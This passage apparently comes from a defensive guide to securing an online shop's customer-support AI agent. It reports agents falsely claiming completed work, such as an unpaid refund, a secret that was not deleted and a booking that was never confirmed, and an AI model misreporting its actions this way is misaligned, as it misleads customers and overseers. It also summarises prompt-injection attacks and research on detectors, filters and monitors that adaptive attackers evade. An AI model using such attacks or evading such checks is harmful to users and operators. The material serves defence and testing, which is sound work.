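One reply from the shop's agent might appear in the customer's browser, on a staff screen and in an email, so it is best to encode it just before each use. Cybernews also recommends cleaning text before storing it, which is a reasonable extra layer, but developers can't predict every place where a saved reply will later appear. Cybernews's advice to allow only certain characters in users' messages would help less, because a customer can describe the HTML they want in ordinary words and let the model supply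 the brackets.

Plain text would be safest, but lists and bold type make long replies easier to read, so the shop can allow a few such elements. Microsoft's link filter failed because it searched for a forbidden pattern and missed the variants. It is safer for a program to parse the whole reply, build the page from a short list of permitted elements, and show anything else as text. Any Markdown syntax the programmers didn't know about then appears as odd punctuation and has no effect.

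Amazon fixed a similar leak in its Q assistant by not rendering links at all, according to *Trust No AI*. The shop can keep useful links if the model never writes their addresses. To recommend a help article, the model outputs the article's number, and the harness looks up the address and title. For a parcel, the harness builds the tracking link from the order record.

Images can come from the product catalogue in the same way. The page's content security policy should allow images and scripts only from the shop's own site, in case the earlier controls fail. The shop should also check whether any service on an allowed site will fetch from or redirect to other addresses, as the Teams service did. Reddy and Gujral suggest a media proxy that fetches an image only if its address carries a valid signature and hasn't expired. If only the operator's code can sign addresses, the model can't add its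 own. Reddy and Gujral's comparison of defences is a reasoned estimate of what would have worked, based on published accounts rather than experiments.

The equivalent control for tools is a fixed format for each argument. The shop's order numbers have four digits, so the harness can reject anything else before `get_order` runs. The number then goes into a parameterised query. A tool that has to run another program should start it directly, without a shell, and pass the arguments as separate items. The harness can choose the file names for uploaded photographs itself.

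A format check doesn't make a tool safe if the tool accepts a whole query or command. OWASP gives the example of a user who asks a database assistant to delete every table. The SQL for that request may be well formed. An operator that wants such a tool needs a read-only database role limited to the user's own rows. Even a simple argument can have the right format without being permitted. For example, 5513 passes a check for a four-digit number whether or not the user is allowed to use it.

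### Names and addresses that don't exist

An answer can pass all of these controls and still be false. OWASP treats this as a separate problem, which it calls overreliance. It would exist even if no user attacked the agent. Language models produce plausible text, so an invented order number or web address usually looks like a real one.

The best measurements concern software packages, bundles of code that programmers install by name from a public registry. In April 2026, Churilov (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they mentioned against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions named a package that didn't exist at the time. A 2024 study that used the same questions found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so nearly all the improvement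 has been in the worst rates.

If a programmer or an agent tries to install a package whose name a model invented, an attacker who has registered that name can run code on the machine. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had been registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

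Checking that a package name exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names invented by small models run locally already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages, which an existence check would approve. An agent that installs software should choose from a reviewed list of packages. The shop has avoided the problem by removing `run_code`.

Checking an agent's answers against outdated data can produce errors. Churilov's earlier versions compared names with registry lists from 2025 and counted some correct import statements as inventions. Fixing this lowered every model's measured rate of invention by about a fifth. Checking the agent's quoted prices against last month's copy of the shop's prices could produce similar errors.

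Web addresses have similar error rates, with more variation:

| What the models supplied | Share that was wrong | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web addresses in citations, by model | 3.0% to 13.3% invented | *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) |
| Sites for signing in to 50 well-known brands | 34% of 131 not the brand's own | Rashid (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* |
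| Addresses of code repositories from before 2019 | 0.9% invented | *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) |
| Addresses of code repositories from 2025 | 92.4% invented | *Beware of Agentic Botnets* |

Most of the wrong sign-in sites in Rashid's test were unregistered or inactive, so a fraudster could have taken them over and collected customers' passwords. Going by the repository figures, the model seems to invent details most often about things it saw little or nothing of in training. At a shop, these would include this week's order numbers, a new courier's website and a returns policy that changed last month. Tools can supply all of this information, but the agent has to call them and report the results correctly.

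Invented policies are harder to count, because a judge has to know the real policy. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged a customer-support agent's answers and flagged policy violations in 12.2% of them in one condition and 6.3% in another. These figures are rough because a model did the judging.

### False reports that the work is done

An agent may say that it has done something when it hasn't, as Ash did in *Agents of Chaos* when it reported that it had deleted a secret. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, checked for such false reports in 9,876 simulated support conversations with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program compared the final state of the database with what the task required. The two didn't match in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those the agent claimed success in its last message. One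 agent, for example, told a customer that it had paid a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it.

Nearly all of these cases came from the airline and retail tasks, where false claims made up 45% to 48% of failures and occurred in 601 of 5,826 conversations, or about one in ten. That count may include some cases where the agent did act but got a detail wrong, because a conversation failed if any part of the final state was incorrect. False claims made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that the action must have worked instead of checking. Newer models may do better, but the shop can't infer its own agent's rate from these figures.

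False claims made up only 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, for instance by looking at their own phone. Advani treats the link between independent checking and the low share of false claims as a hypothesis, because the study had only one set of tasks of this kind.

Asking another model to review the conversation doesn't help much. Advani tried five models as judges with several prompts and scored each on how well it separated false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task description. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. When each method could flag 10% of conversations, a simple classifier based on word patterns caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags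 were false alarms, and a shop that can query its own refund records doesn't need to infer the outcome from the conversation.

Sometimes the agent calls the right tool but gets nothing useful back. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this with requests for exact values, such as an account balance, and made every tool call fail. With a typical operator's prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied dishonestly 14.1% of the time, either presenting a value that the tool result didn't support or giving a false reason for not answering.

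The rate of dishonest replies depended almost entirely on how the tool reported the failure. When the tool returned "error", none of the replies were dishonest. When it returned "ok" but the value was missing or unreadable, the rate varied with the kind of failure and reached 45.3% when a "redacted" marker replaced the value. That percentage includes replies that repeated the marker as if it were the answer, so the model made up a figure less often than that.

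Adding an instruction to the prompt that told the model to begin each answer by stating whether the tool had returned a usable value reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. With the prompt from CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, the rate was still about 6% after the same instruction was added. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the study doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result.

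The shop can apply the finding more directly by having its tools report failures as errors. If an order record arrives without a delivery status, `get_order` should return "error: status unavailable" instead of an incomplete record. Sethi and colleagues propose this as future work and haven't tested it, but it is easy to implement and doesn't depend on the model detecting the missing status.

An agent's false reports can end up in records outside the chat. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a reservation page without taking the snapshot it needed to check. It then added two flights to the user's calendar as "confirmed" and reported that the booking was complete. Someone who checked only the calendar would have seen what looked like independent confirmation.

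### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An operator may have to pay for its agent's mistakes, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about a chatbot's wrong answer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

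Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for the chatbot because it was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 in total with interest and fees.

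The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy, but the airline still lost. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or know which part was right. An operator should not expect a link, or a general warning to "verify important information", to work as a defence.

The decision has limits as a guide. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The claim also succeeded partly because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. A customer who spends an hour persuading the shop's agent to promise a two-year return period would probably find that harder to show. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary on Barry Sookman's website, describes the ruling as an incremental development of the law on automated tools. Still, the ruling clearly shows that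 a chatbot's answer may support the customer's case rather than the operator's.

### An answer is not evidence about the system it describes

Nobody should treat an agent's answer as evidence about the system it describes. The agent may say that a refund went through when it didn't. Ordinary code should read prices, balances, permissions and completed actions from the system of record, the database or service that holds the authoritative data, and show them to the user. The same caution applies when an agent describes its own instructions or seems to reveal a secret, since it may have invented them.

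The model can still choose what to show. When a customer asks what a lamp costs, the model finds the lamp and has the harness display the price. The harness reads the price from the catalogue and puts it in a box beside the reply, so the model can't miscopy it.

The harness can also check identifiers in the model's own text. If a reply contains something that looks like an order or tracking number, the harness can search for it in the records it has fetched for this customer and hold the reply back if the number isn't there. This would catch an invented tracking number, though not a real one attached to the wrong parcel.

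Other software needs to follow the rule too. For example, a helpdesk program shouldn't close a complaint because the agent's last message said the problem was solved.

### A refund the agent didn't make

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 5512, an $86 coffee grinder that hasn't arrived. The model correctly calls `issue_refund` with "lost" as the reason. But the order is marked "delayed" in the courier's record, so the code blocks the automatic refund and sends the request to staff. The agent then tells the customer that it has refunded the $86 and that the money should arrive within five days.

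If the customer sees only the chat, they may buy another grinder elsewhere and wait for the refund. When they complain a week later, the employee who opens the conversation sees the agent's statement that it has already made the refund, and may tell them to wait longer. Another employee might believe the customer that nothing arrived and pay without noticing the request in the queue. The permission checks worked and no money went to the wrong person, but the shop misled a customer and may be liable for it.

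To prevent this, the shop can display the refund's real status next to the conversation for every order that the customer discusses:

```
show_refund_status(order_number):
    order = orders.find(number = order_number, owner = session.customer_id)
    if order is missing:
        show nothing
    else if payment_company confirms a refund for this order:
        show "Refunded", with the amount and date
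    else if refunds contains this order:
        show "Approved. Payment not yet confirmed."
    else if staff_queue contains this order:
        show "Waiting for a staff decision. No money sent."
    else:
        show "No refund requested."
```

The harness runs this code whether or not the model called a tool, so it also covers an agent that claims a refund without attempting one. The code distinguishes approval from payment because the shop's own database can confirm that the shop approved a refund, but only the payment company can confirm that it sent the money. If the connection to that company fails, the display should show that the status is unavailable rather than default to "No refund requested".

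In the grinder example, the customer would now see the agent's false sentence beside a box showing that no money has been sent. This is better than the sentence alone but still confusing, and after *Moffatt* the shop shouldn't count on customers to work out which to believe. The shop can have the harness write the whole message whenever the conversation involves a refund attempt, and let the model add only a question or an apology chosen from a fixed list. Refund confirmations by email should also come from the payment record, never the chat.

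### How much checking is worth it

An agent would be no better than a slow search box if an employee had to approve each reply. One objection is that the same is true of any agent whose every answer needs checking.

But mistakes differ in what they cost, and so do checks. Checking an answer is worthwhile if

*p* × *c* > *k*

where *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *c* is the cost of the mistake and *k* is the cost of the check. Suppose an employee's check costs $2. If a wrong answer about returns costs the shop $30 on average, a person should check all such answers only if more than one in 15 is wrong. Reading a refund's status from the database costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so it is worth doing even if the agent is almost always right. (Likelihood is useful here, unlike in the inventory, because these are honest mistakes.)

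The shop could sort its agent's answers like this:

| Answer | What a mistake would cost | What the shop does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas for a gift | A little of the customer's time | Lets the agent answer |
| How to clean a coffee grinder | Perhaps a damaged grinder | Has the agent answer from the help articles |
| How long customers have to return goods | Up to the price of the order | Has code insert the period from the current policy |
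| A price, an order's status or a completed refund | Money and the customer's trust | Has code read and display the record |
| Whether a food gift contains nuts | Possibly someone's life | Shows the manufacturer's ingredients list, or passes the question to staff if there isn't one |

The agent keeps most of its usefulness. It can still understand a badly worded question, find the right order among several, and explain a policy in the customer's language. Code supplies the few facts that someone might act on, and the customer doesn't have to wait for a person.

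Errors are still possible in the third row. The code will insert the correct return period for the policy the model chose, but the model may have misinterpreted the question and chosen the policy for clothes when the customer bought a lamp. If the customer's order is on record, the harness can use the product type to choose the policy. Otherwise, the display should name the products the policy covers.

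An operator also shouldn't judge this design by its error rate alone. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* points out that an agent can lower its rate of false answers by answering less, asking more questions or passing customers to staff. The shop should therefore also count how many customers get what they came for without an employee's help, and reconsider any check that lowers this number without preventing costly mistakes.

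## What filters and model training add

The ownership check in `get_order` gives the same result however a customer words the request. Operators also have defences that only make a bad outcome less likely. These include training the model to resist manipulation, scanning messages and answers, monitoring the model's internal activity, and planting fake credentials. They are worth having, but an operator has to know which risks can be left to them.

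### What each defence examines

AI companies train models to rank instructions by their source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the order as system prompt, user, conversation history and then tool results. Training uses conversations in which these sources conflict and rewards the model for following the higher-ranking one. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats prompt injection and system-prompt extraction as failures of the same ranking, so one kind of training may reduce both. OpenAI trained a version of its small model GPT-5 Mini to follow the ranking. The model's score on conflicts between the system prompt and the user rose from 0.84 to 0.95, but a chat preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

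The trained model can still give a user's request too much weight, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes. The ranking also depends on the harness labelling each source correctly. If the shop's harness pasted a courier's page into the system prompt, the page would get the highest rank.

A message filter is a separate program, often a small model, that reads each message or fetched page and estimates whether it contains an attack. It checks the wording but not the facts behind it, so it cannot distinguish a customer asking "Where is order 5513?" about their own order from an intrusion by anyone else asking the same question.

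An answer filter checks the reply before the harness sends it. The simplest kind searches for exact strings that should never appear, such as a known password. It works no matter how the user persuaded the model, but it misses a secret that the model has reworded, encoded or spread over several replies.

Some detectors use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a prompt. A small classifier can learn which patterns in these numbers tend to precede a leak and raise an alarm before the model produces any text. The shop rents its model and doesn't have access to the activations, so it can't add such a detector itself.

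A decoy credential is a fake key that no legitimate process uses. The operator plants it where an attacker might look and raises an alarm if it appears in a reply. The shop could also set its database to flag any attempt to log in with the decoy, which would catch a copy that the reply check missed because it was encoded.

### Detecting credential leaks from internal activity

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) combines an internal detector, decoy credentials and a running total of what a conversation has revealed. In its threat model, real credentials sit in the context beside untrusted text, some of which the attacker wrote. The attacker may ask for a credential directly, in encoded form or a little at a time. They may know that monitors exist but not how the operator has set them, and they can't change the model, the system prompt or the monitors.

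The internal detector reads activations in the last quarter of the model's layers, just before the reply begins, and measures how far they are from the activations that harmless prompts produce. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it scored an AUROC of 0.998, meaning a 99.8% chance that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. LlamaGuard, a text classifier, scored 0.85 and wrongly flagged 18%. The internal detector also remained accurate when attackers requested encodings that were not in its training data.

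A separate test on single-message attacks compared whole systems:

| Defence | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message filter | 60% | 15% |
| Answer filter | 55% | 8% |
| Search for decoys in the reply | 30% | 0% |
| Internal detector | 88% | 1.5% |
| The full system | 94% | 1.8% |
| The full system without the internal detector | 71% | 0.8% |

If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. Suppose the shop's agent receives 10,000 messages a day and ten are attacks. The full system would catch about nine of them and flag about 180 honest messages, so only about one alarm in 20 would be genuine. Staff could use the alarms to decide which conversations to read first, but the alarms aren't accurate enough to justify suspending customers automatically.

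The test for slow leaks used 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, in which four to eight turns gave away part of a secret. The monitor estimates how many bits of information each reply reveals and acts as the total approaches 10 bits. It caught 90% of the attacks and blocked no harmless conversations, while LlamaGuard, judging each turn separately, caught 12%. In the attacks the monitor missed, the leaks came early and the conversation ended before the total was high enough for it to act.

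Chauhan and Revankar call these results preliminary and say that accuracy this high needs independent replication. They knew where the credentials were in each prompt, but an operator may not. The bit count is an estimate that can be too low, and it restarts with each conversation, so an attacker can reset it by opening a new one. The prototype also does not cover the arguments of tool calls, where many agents use their credentials.

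Their formula for decoys shows why the shop's credential broker helps here too. If the context contains *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and an attacker leaks one at random, the probability of an alarm is

*P* = (1 − *β*) × *k* / (*m* + *k*)

where *β* is the chance that the search misses a leaked decoy. With one real key, nine decoys and a *β* of 1%, this is about 89%, and much less if the attacker can tell which key is real. The broker keeps every real key out of the context, so *m* is 0 and the probability rises to 99%. A customer who only wants a stranger's address would never touch a decoy, though.

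### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many published defences looked strong because their designers tested them on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 of them with methods that learn from each failure. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero for attackers, and most of the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time:

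- Two techniques that rearrange or mark text in the prompt went from a success rate as low as 1% for attackers to more than 95%.
- A model trained to resist injection went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of four message filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71%.

These attackers had a lot of computing power, and the ones attacking filters could see each filter's confidence score, which the shop's customers could not, so the shop should not expect its own filter to fail 90% of the time. A later test on a small open model, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found a smaller difference. Averaged over several defences, fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and adaptive ones 41.8%. A better score on a fixed test may also not mean better protection. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector with a 10% better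 score is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade, and *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that do well on one benchmark often fail on others.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the shop's situation, because the attacker was the user. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round to a model with three secrets in its system prompt. A message filter held until round 39, and written rules against disclosure held until round 49. A label marking the system prompt as higher priority, without any special training, held until round 247. Defeating that label took almost 2,500 messages, but a script can send that many.

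An answer filter that blocked any reply containing part of the system prompt had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. But the filter and the scoring both relied on exact matching, so an encoded secret would have passed the filter and been counted as safe. This makes the result much weaker evidence than it seems. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells security testing, acknowledge this gap but still recommend answer filtering as the main defence. They also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts, which is better because it leaves no secret to encode.

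Attackers are also improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had 16 agents share notes while searching for indirect injections that would trigger a harmless but unrelated tool call. The tests covered 100 scenarios, with outside filters switched off. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87 scenarios over 150 attempts and in 66 over the full budget of 320. Three open-weight models each resisted in only one scenario over the full budget.

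When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted for 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. This fell to 87 scenarios only when the attacking agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. The same defence can therefore become less effective when attackers use a stronger model.

### Recent figures from AI companies

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones in automated tests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood 96.23% of indirect attacks. The security firm Gray Swan also tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 selected indirect attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

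Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better still on a Gray Swan test, at 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The 2.0% and 8.5% are not strictly comparable, because the two companies may have used different sets of Gray Swan attacks. As a browser agent, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. Both companies have since released newer models, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

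These are large improvements, and the figure for direct attacks matters more for a public chat box. But these figures measure attempts in a company's own test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes this limit for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, and warns against treating such figures as the chance of a real breach.

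### Why a low failure rate is not a boundary

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

With *p* = 0.5% and *k* = 500, this is about 92%. The lower rows of the table use the failure rates that OpenAI reported for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 500 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
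| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 22% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 5% | 63% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates success when some attacks or targets are much harder than others. Suppose one trick in 200 always works and the other 199 never do. The average success rate is 0.5%, but someone who repeats a failed trick 500 times will never succeed. Older figures for Claude Opus 4.5, in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show a similar pattern. Single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

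The formula gives too low a figure when attackers learn. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, the attacker got almost nothing for many rounds and then extracted nearly everything in a single round. Attackers also share what works, so once someone posts a successful trick on a forum, the next person's first attempt may have a far better chance than 0.01%.

The ownership check in `get_order` can also fail if a programmer makes a mistake, but the shop can find the faulty line and fix it. Once the check is correct, it will refuse a customer who asks for order 5513 every time, even if they try 10,000 times. Nobody can yet find and fix the fault in a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts, which is one reason to doubt that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix.

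### What these defences are good for

People who misuse the shop's agent might paste in a trick from a video or try to get free help with homework. Most won't run a swarm of agents to attack it. Nasr and colleagues bypassed every filter they tested, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Filters also make determined attackers spend more time. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. The remaining risk is far too high for a refund tool that has no other protection, but the extra attempts give staff more time to notice the attack.

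Alerts are more useful in combination. A flagged message alone is probably a false alarm. If `get_order` also rejects a request for another customer's order in the same conversation, an attack is much more likely.

Some harms have nothing to do with permissions. A customer of the shop might mention in a complaint about a late parcel that they want to hurt themselves. The customer is allowed to send that message, and a rule about who owns an order can't determine how the agent should reply. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is clear only from the conversation as a whole. Training and classifiers make errors, but they are the best tools available for these cases.

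The shop's risks therefore divide like this:

| Risk | What training, filters and decoys add | What the shop should rely on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer reads a stranger's order | Fewer attempts reach the tool, and staff get alerts | The ownership check |
| Someone steals the database key | A decoy may reveal the search for it | The credential broker |
| A customer claims a refund they aren't owed | Little, because a plain lie looks like an honest claim | The courier's record and the refund caps |
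| A hostile page makes the agent send out an address | The model usually ignores the page | The list of sites that `fetch_page` may open |
| People use the agent for homework | Most of the protection | Training and a filter, with a spending limit |
| The agent is rude or mishandles a message about self-harm | Nearly all of the protection | Training and a filter, with a quick way to reach staff |

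In the first four rows, the controls on the right work even if an attacker controls the model, so the shop can set its filters to suit honest customers. In the last two rows, the shop has to accept some failures, and the number may change whenever the AI company replaces the model.

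## Testing the agent and investigating reported leaks

The shop can test the ownership check in `get_order` by signing in as one customer and requesting another's order. The model is harder to test because it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. The test plan therefore starts with the tools alone and adds conversations with the model after the tools pass.

The shop needs two fake customers, A and B, each with orders, saved notes and past conversations. It should test on a separate copy of the system, as Eykholt and colleagues did with the GitHub assistant, so that a successful attack can't reach real customers. The copy needs the same settings and database role as the live system. If only the live system connects as an administrator, the row-level rules will work in the test but won't protect real customers.

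### Calling each tool as the wrong customer

The tester signs in as user A and sends the harness handwritten tool calls containing user B's identifiers. The tester bypasses the model because it might refuse to make these calls, which would hide a missing access check.

| Request made as customer A | What counts as a pass |
| --- | --- |
| `get_order` with B's order number | "order not found", exactly as for a number that doesn't exist |
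| `issue_refund` with B's order number | A refusal, no new refund record and no request to the payment company |
| `issue_refund` twice at the same moment for A's own lost parcel | One refund |
| `save_note` with the number of an address in B's account | A refusal, and B's notes stay the same |
| `fetch_page` with a courier's link that redirects to another site | No request reaches the other site |
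| B's saved conversation, requested by its identifier | "not found" |

The tester should check the database and the payment company's test account as well as the tool's reply, since a faulty tool could return an error after sending the money. The tester should also confirm that user A can fetch their own order, because otherwise a tool that refuses everyone would pass.

Repeating one of these calls 300 times adds little, because the same code will normally give the same answer. Testers learn more by covering every row of the inventory, including routes that bypass the agent, such as the debugging page that Eykholt and colleagues found.

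### Looking for canary records by conversation

A canary record is a unique fake record that the operator plants so that its appearance in the wrong place proves a leak. The shop might give customer B a delivery address containing the code K7QX29MBTR. There are about 3.7 quadrillion codes of ten letters and digits, so the model won't produce this one by chance. A canary named "John Smith" wouldn't prove a leak, since a model could easily invent that name.

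B's orders, notes, conversations and uploaded files should each have a different canary, so that a leaked code also identifies its source. The shop can also put one in a staff note on A's own order, because A shouldn't see that note either.

The tester then signs in as A and tries to get the agent to reveal the canaries in conversation. Some attempts should be plain questions, and others should use false identities, long conversations, requests for encoded answers, or a hostile page on a test copy of a courier's site. The tester must never type a canary into A's chat, because the agent could then repeat it even if nothing had leaked.

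The test passes only if no canary appears anywhere in A's context, in a tool call or in a reply. Checking only replies could miss a leak, because the model might encode the address, which would defeat a search for exact text, or might have the address but not mention it. The harness can search the context before the model can alter the text, and a canary there is a failure even if the model never repeats it.

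The shop can also leave a few fake customers with canary codes in the live system. If one of these codes enters a real customer's context, the harness can raise an alarm immediately.

### Testing again in later sessions

Some leaks appear only after a delay or a particular order of events. B should save a note, upload a photograph, ask some common questions, and then sign out. The tester repeats the search as A immediately, in a new session, and again the next day, in case a reused sandbox still holds B's files.

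The tester should also check whether one user can plant false information that reaches another. The tester signs in as A and tries to save a false statement about the returns policy, then signs in as B and asks about returns. Other tests should have A and B ask the same question, send requests at the same time, and cancel some of them halfway, since a cancelled request triggered the 2023 ChatGPT leak.

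The shop passes if neither customer's text enters the other's context and B can still use B's own note. After B deletes the note, it should also be gone from B's later sessions.

Deletion needs its own test because revoking an agent's access to a source doesn't remove what the agent has already copied from it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675*, the founder Claire Vo disconnected Instinct, a personal assistant, from a Google account, and three hours later it summarised emails from that account. Instinct had kept copies for searching.

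### When to run the tests again

The shop should rerun the plan whenever the model, the system prompt, a tool or the harness changes. It should also rerun the plan on a regular schedule, because the AI company may update the model without changing its name. The direct tool tests use few enough resources to run every night.

Small changes in wording can determine whether an attack succeeds. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes tests that Perplexity commissioned before launching its Comet browser. In one attack, a fake system warning made the browser's agent send out the user's Gmail messages. The warning contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the agent identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it, so a test using only the corrected version would have missed the vulnerability.

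Trail of Bits recommends building a library of attacks and running it regularly. A rerun passes if every direct call gives the expected result, no canary appears, and the agent still completes a fixed set of honest tasks. The honest tasks are needed because an agent could avoid leaks by refusing every request.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the shop tests whether its agent will follow a hostile page, and it doesn't do so in any of *n* trials. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

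(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have less than a 5% chance of happening. If the rate were exactly 1%, someone making another 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The shop would need 3,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

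Those trials also have to be independent. If the tester sends 30 different messages ten times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the wording, the 300 trials give the shop about as much information as 30 would, and the bound is nearer 10%. After a failure and a repair, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

Even with thousands of independent trials, the bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and an attacker can change their approach after each failure. Eykholt and colleagues found that the GitHub assistant gave detailed feedback even when an injection failed, and that attackers could practise on their own repositories before choosing a valuable target. The shop's customers can likewise practise on their own orders.

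The shop should therefore also have people or an automated attacker try new approaches for a fixed amount of time. Testers should see the code. Eykholt and colleagues had the code and an infrastructure diagram, which they say weren't necessary but made the work faster. The shop should record the result in full, for example as "no leak in 40 hours by two testers who had read the code". That is more honest than "secure", and the next person can use it to see what nobody has tried.

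The 3/*n* bound matters most when the outcome depends on the model's choice, as with the hostile page, and much less for the ownership check.

### Telling a leak from an invention

A customer who reports seeing a stranger's details may have found a real leak, or the model may have invented them. In November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* described internal Meta posts about messages from the company's personal agent, Muse, that seemed meant for other people. Employees feared Muse was mixing up conversations from different accounts.

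One employee was chatting with Muse about the weather and tides when it added two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab, according to the Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані*. The employee had never given Muse a bank account or discussed banking with it. Meta said that the model had invented many of the suspicious alerts and that the company had already dealt with the problem. Reuters couldn't confirm that anyone's confidential data had reached another user, according to a Japanese summary, 男子ハック's *Meta「Muse」で情報漏洩の懸念。他人のものに見える口座残高を通知か* (2026).

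The exact cents don't prove that the balance is real, because a model can invent a precise balance as easily as a round one. Meta's explanation may be right, but it covers only "many" of the alerts, and outsiders can't check it without Meta's records. Regulators can demand those records. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Montana's attorney general has formally requested documents on how Meta uses Muse users' data and given the company 30 days to respond.

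Another of the Muse reports may have a different explanation. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes a reminder from Muse on an employee's phone to answer her sister's message on the encrypted service Signal. Reuters and others found in tests that Muse could read Signal messages through Android's permission to see notifications. The message was probably the employee's own data, which had reached Muse by a route she didn't know about. Separating accounts better wouldn't fix this privacy problem.

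Screenshots could not settle a September 2026 report that Instinct had shown a stranger's financial document. A genuine screenshot proves only that certain words appeared on a screen. The operator has to find out where they came from:

1. Record the exact text, the time and the account, and find that response in the logs.
2. Search the stored records for the text, using a copy of the data from that time if possible, since someone may have changed or deleted the record since.
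3. Look for the text in the context of that response, and trace which tool or store supplied it.
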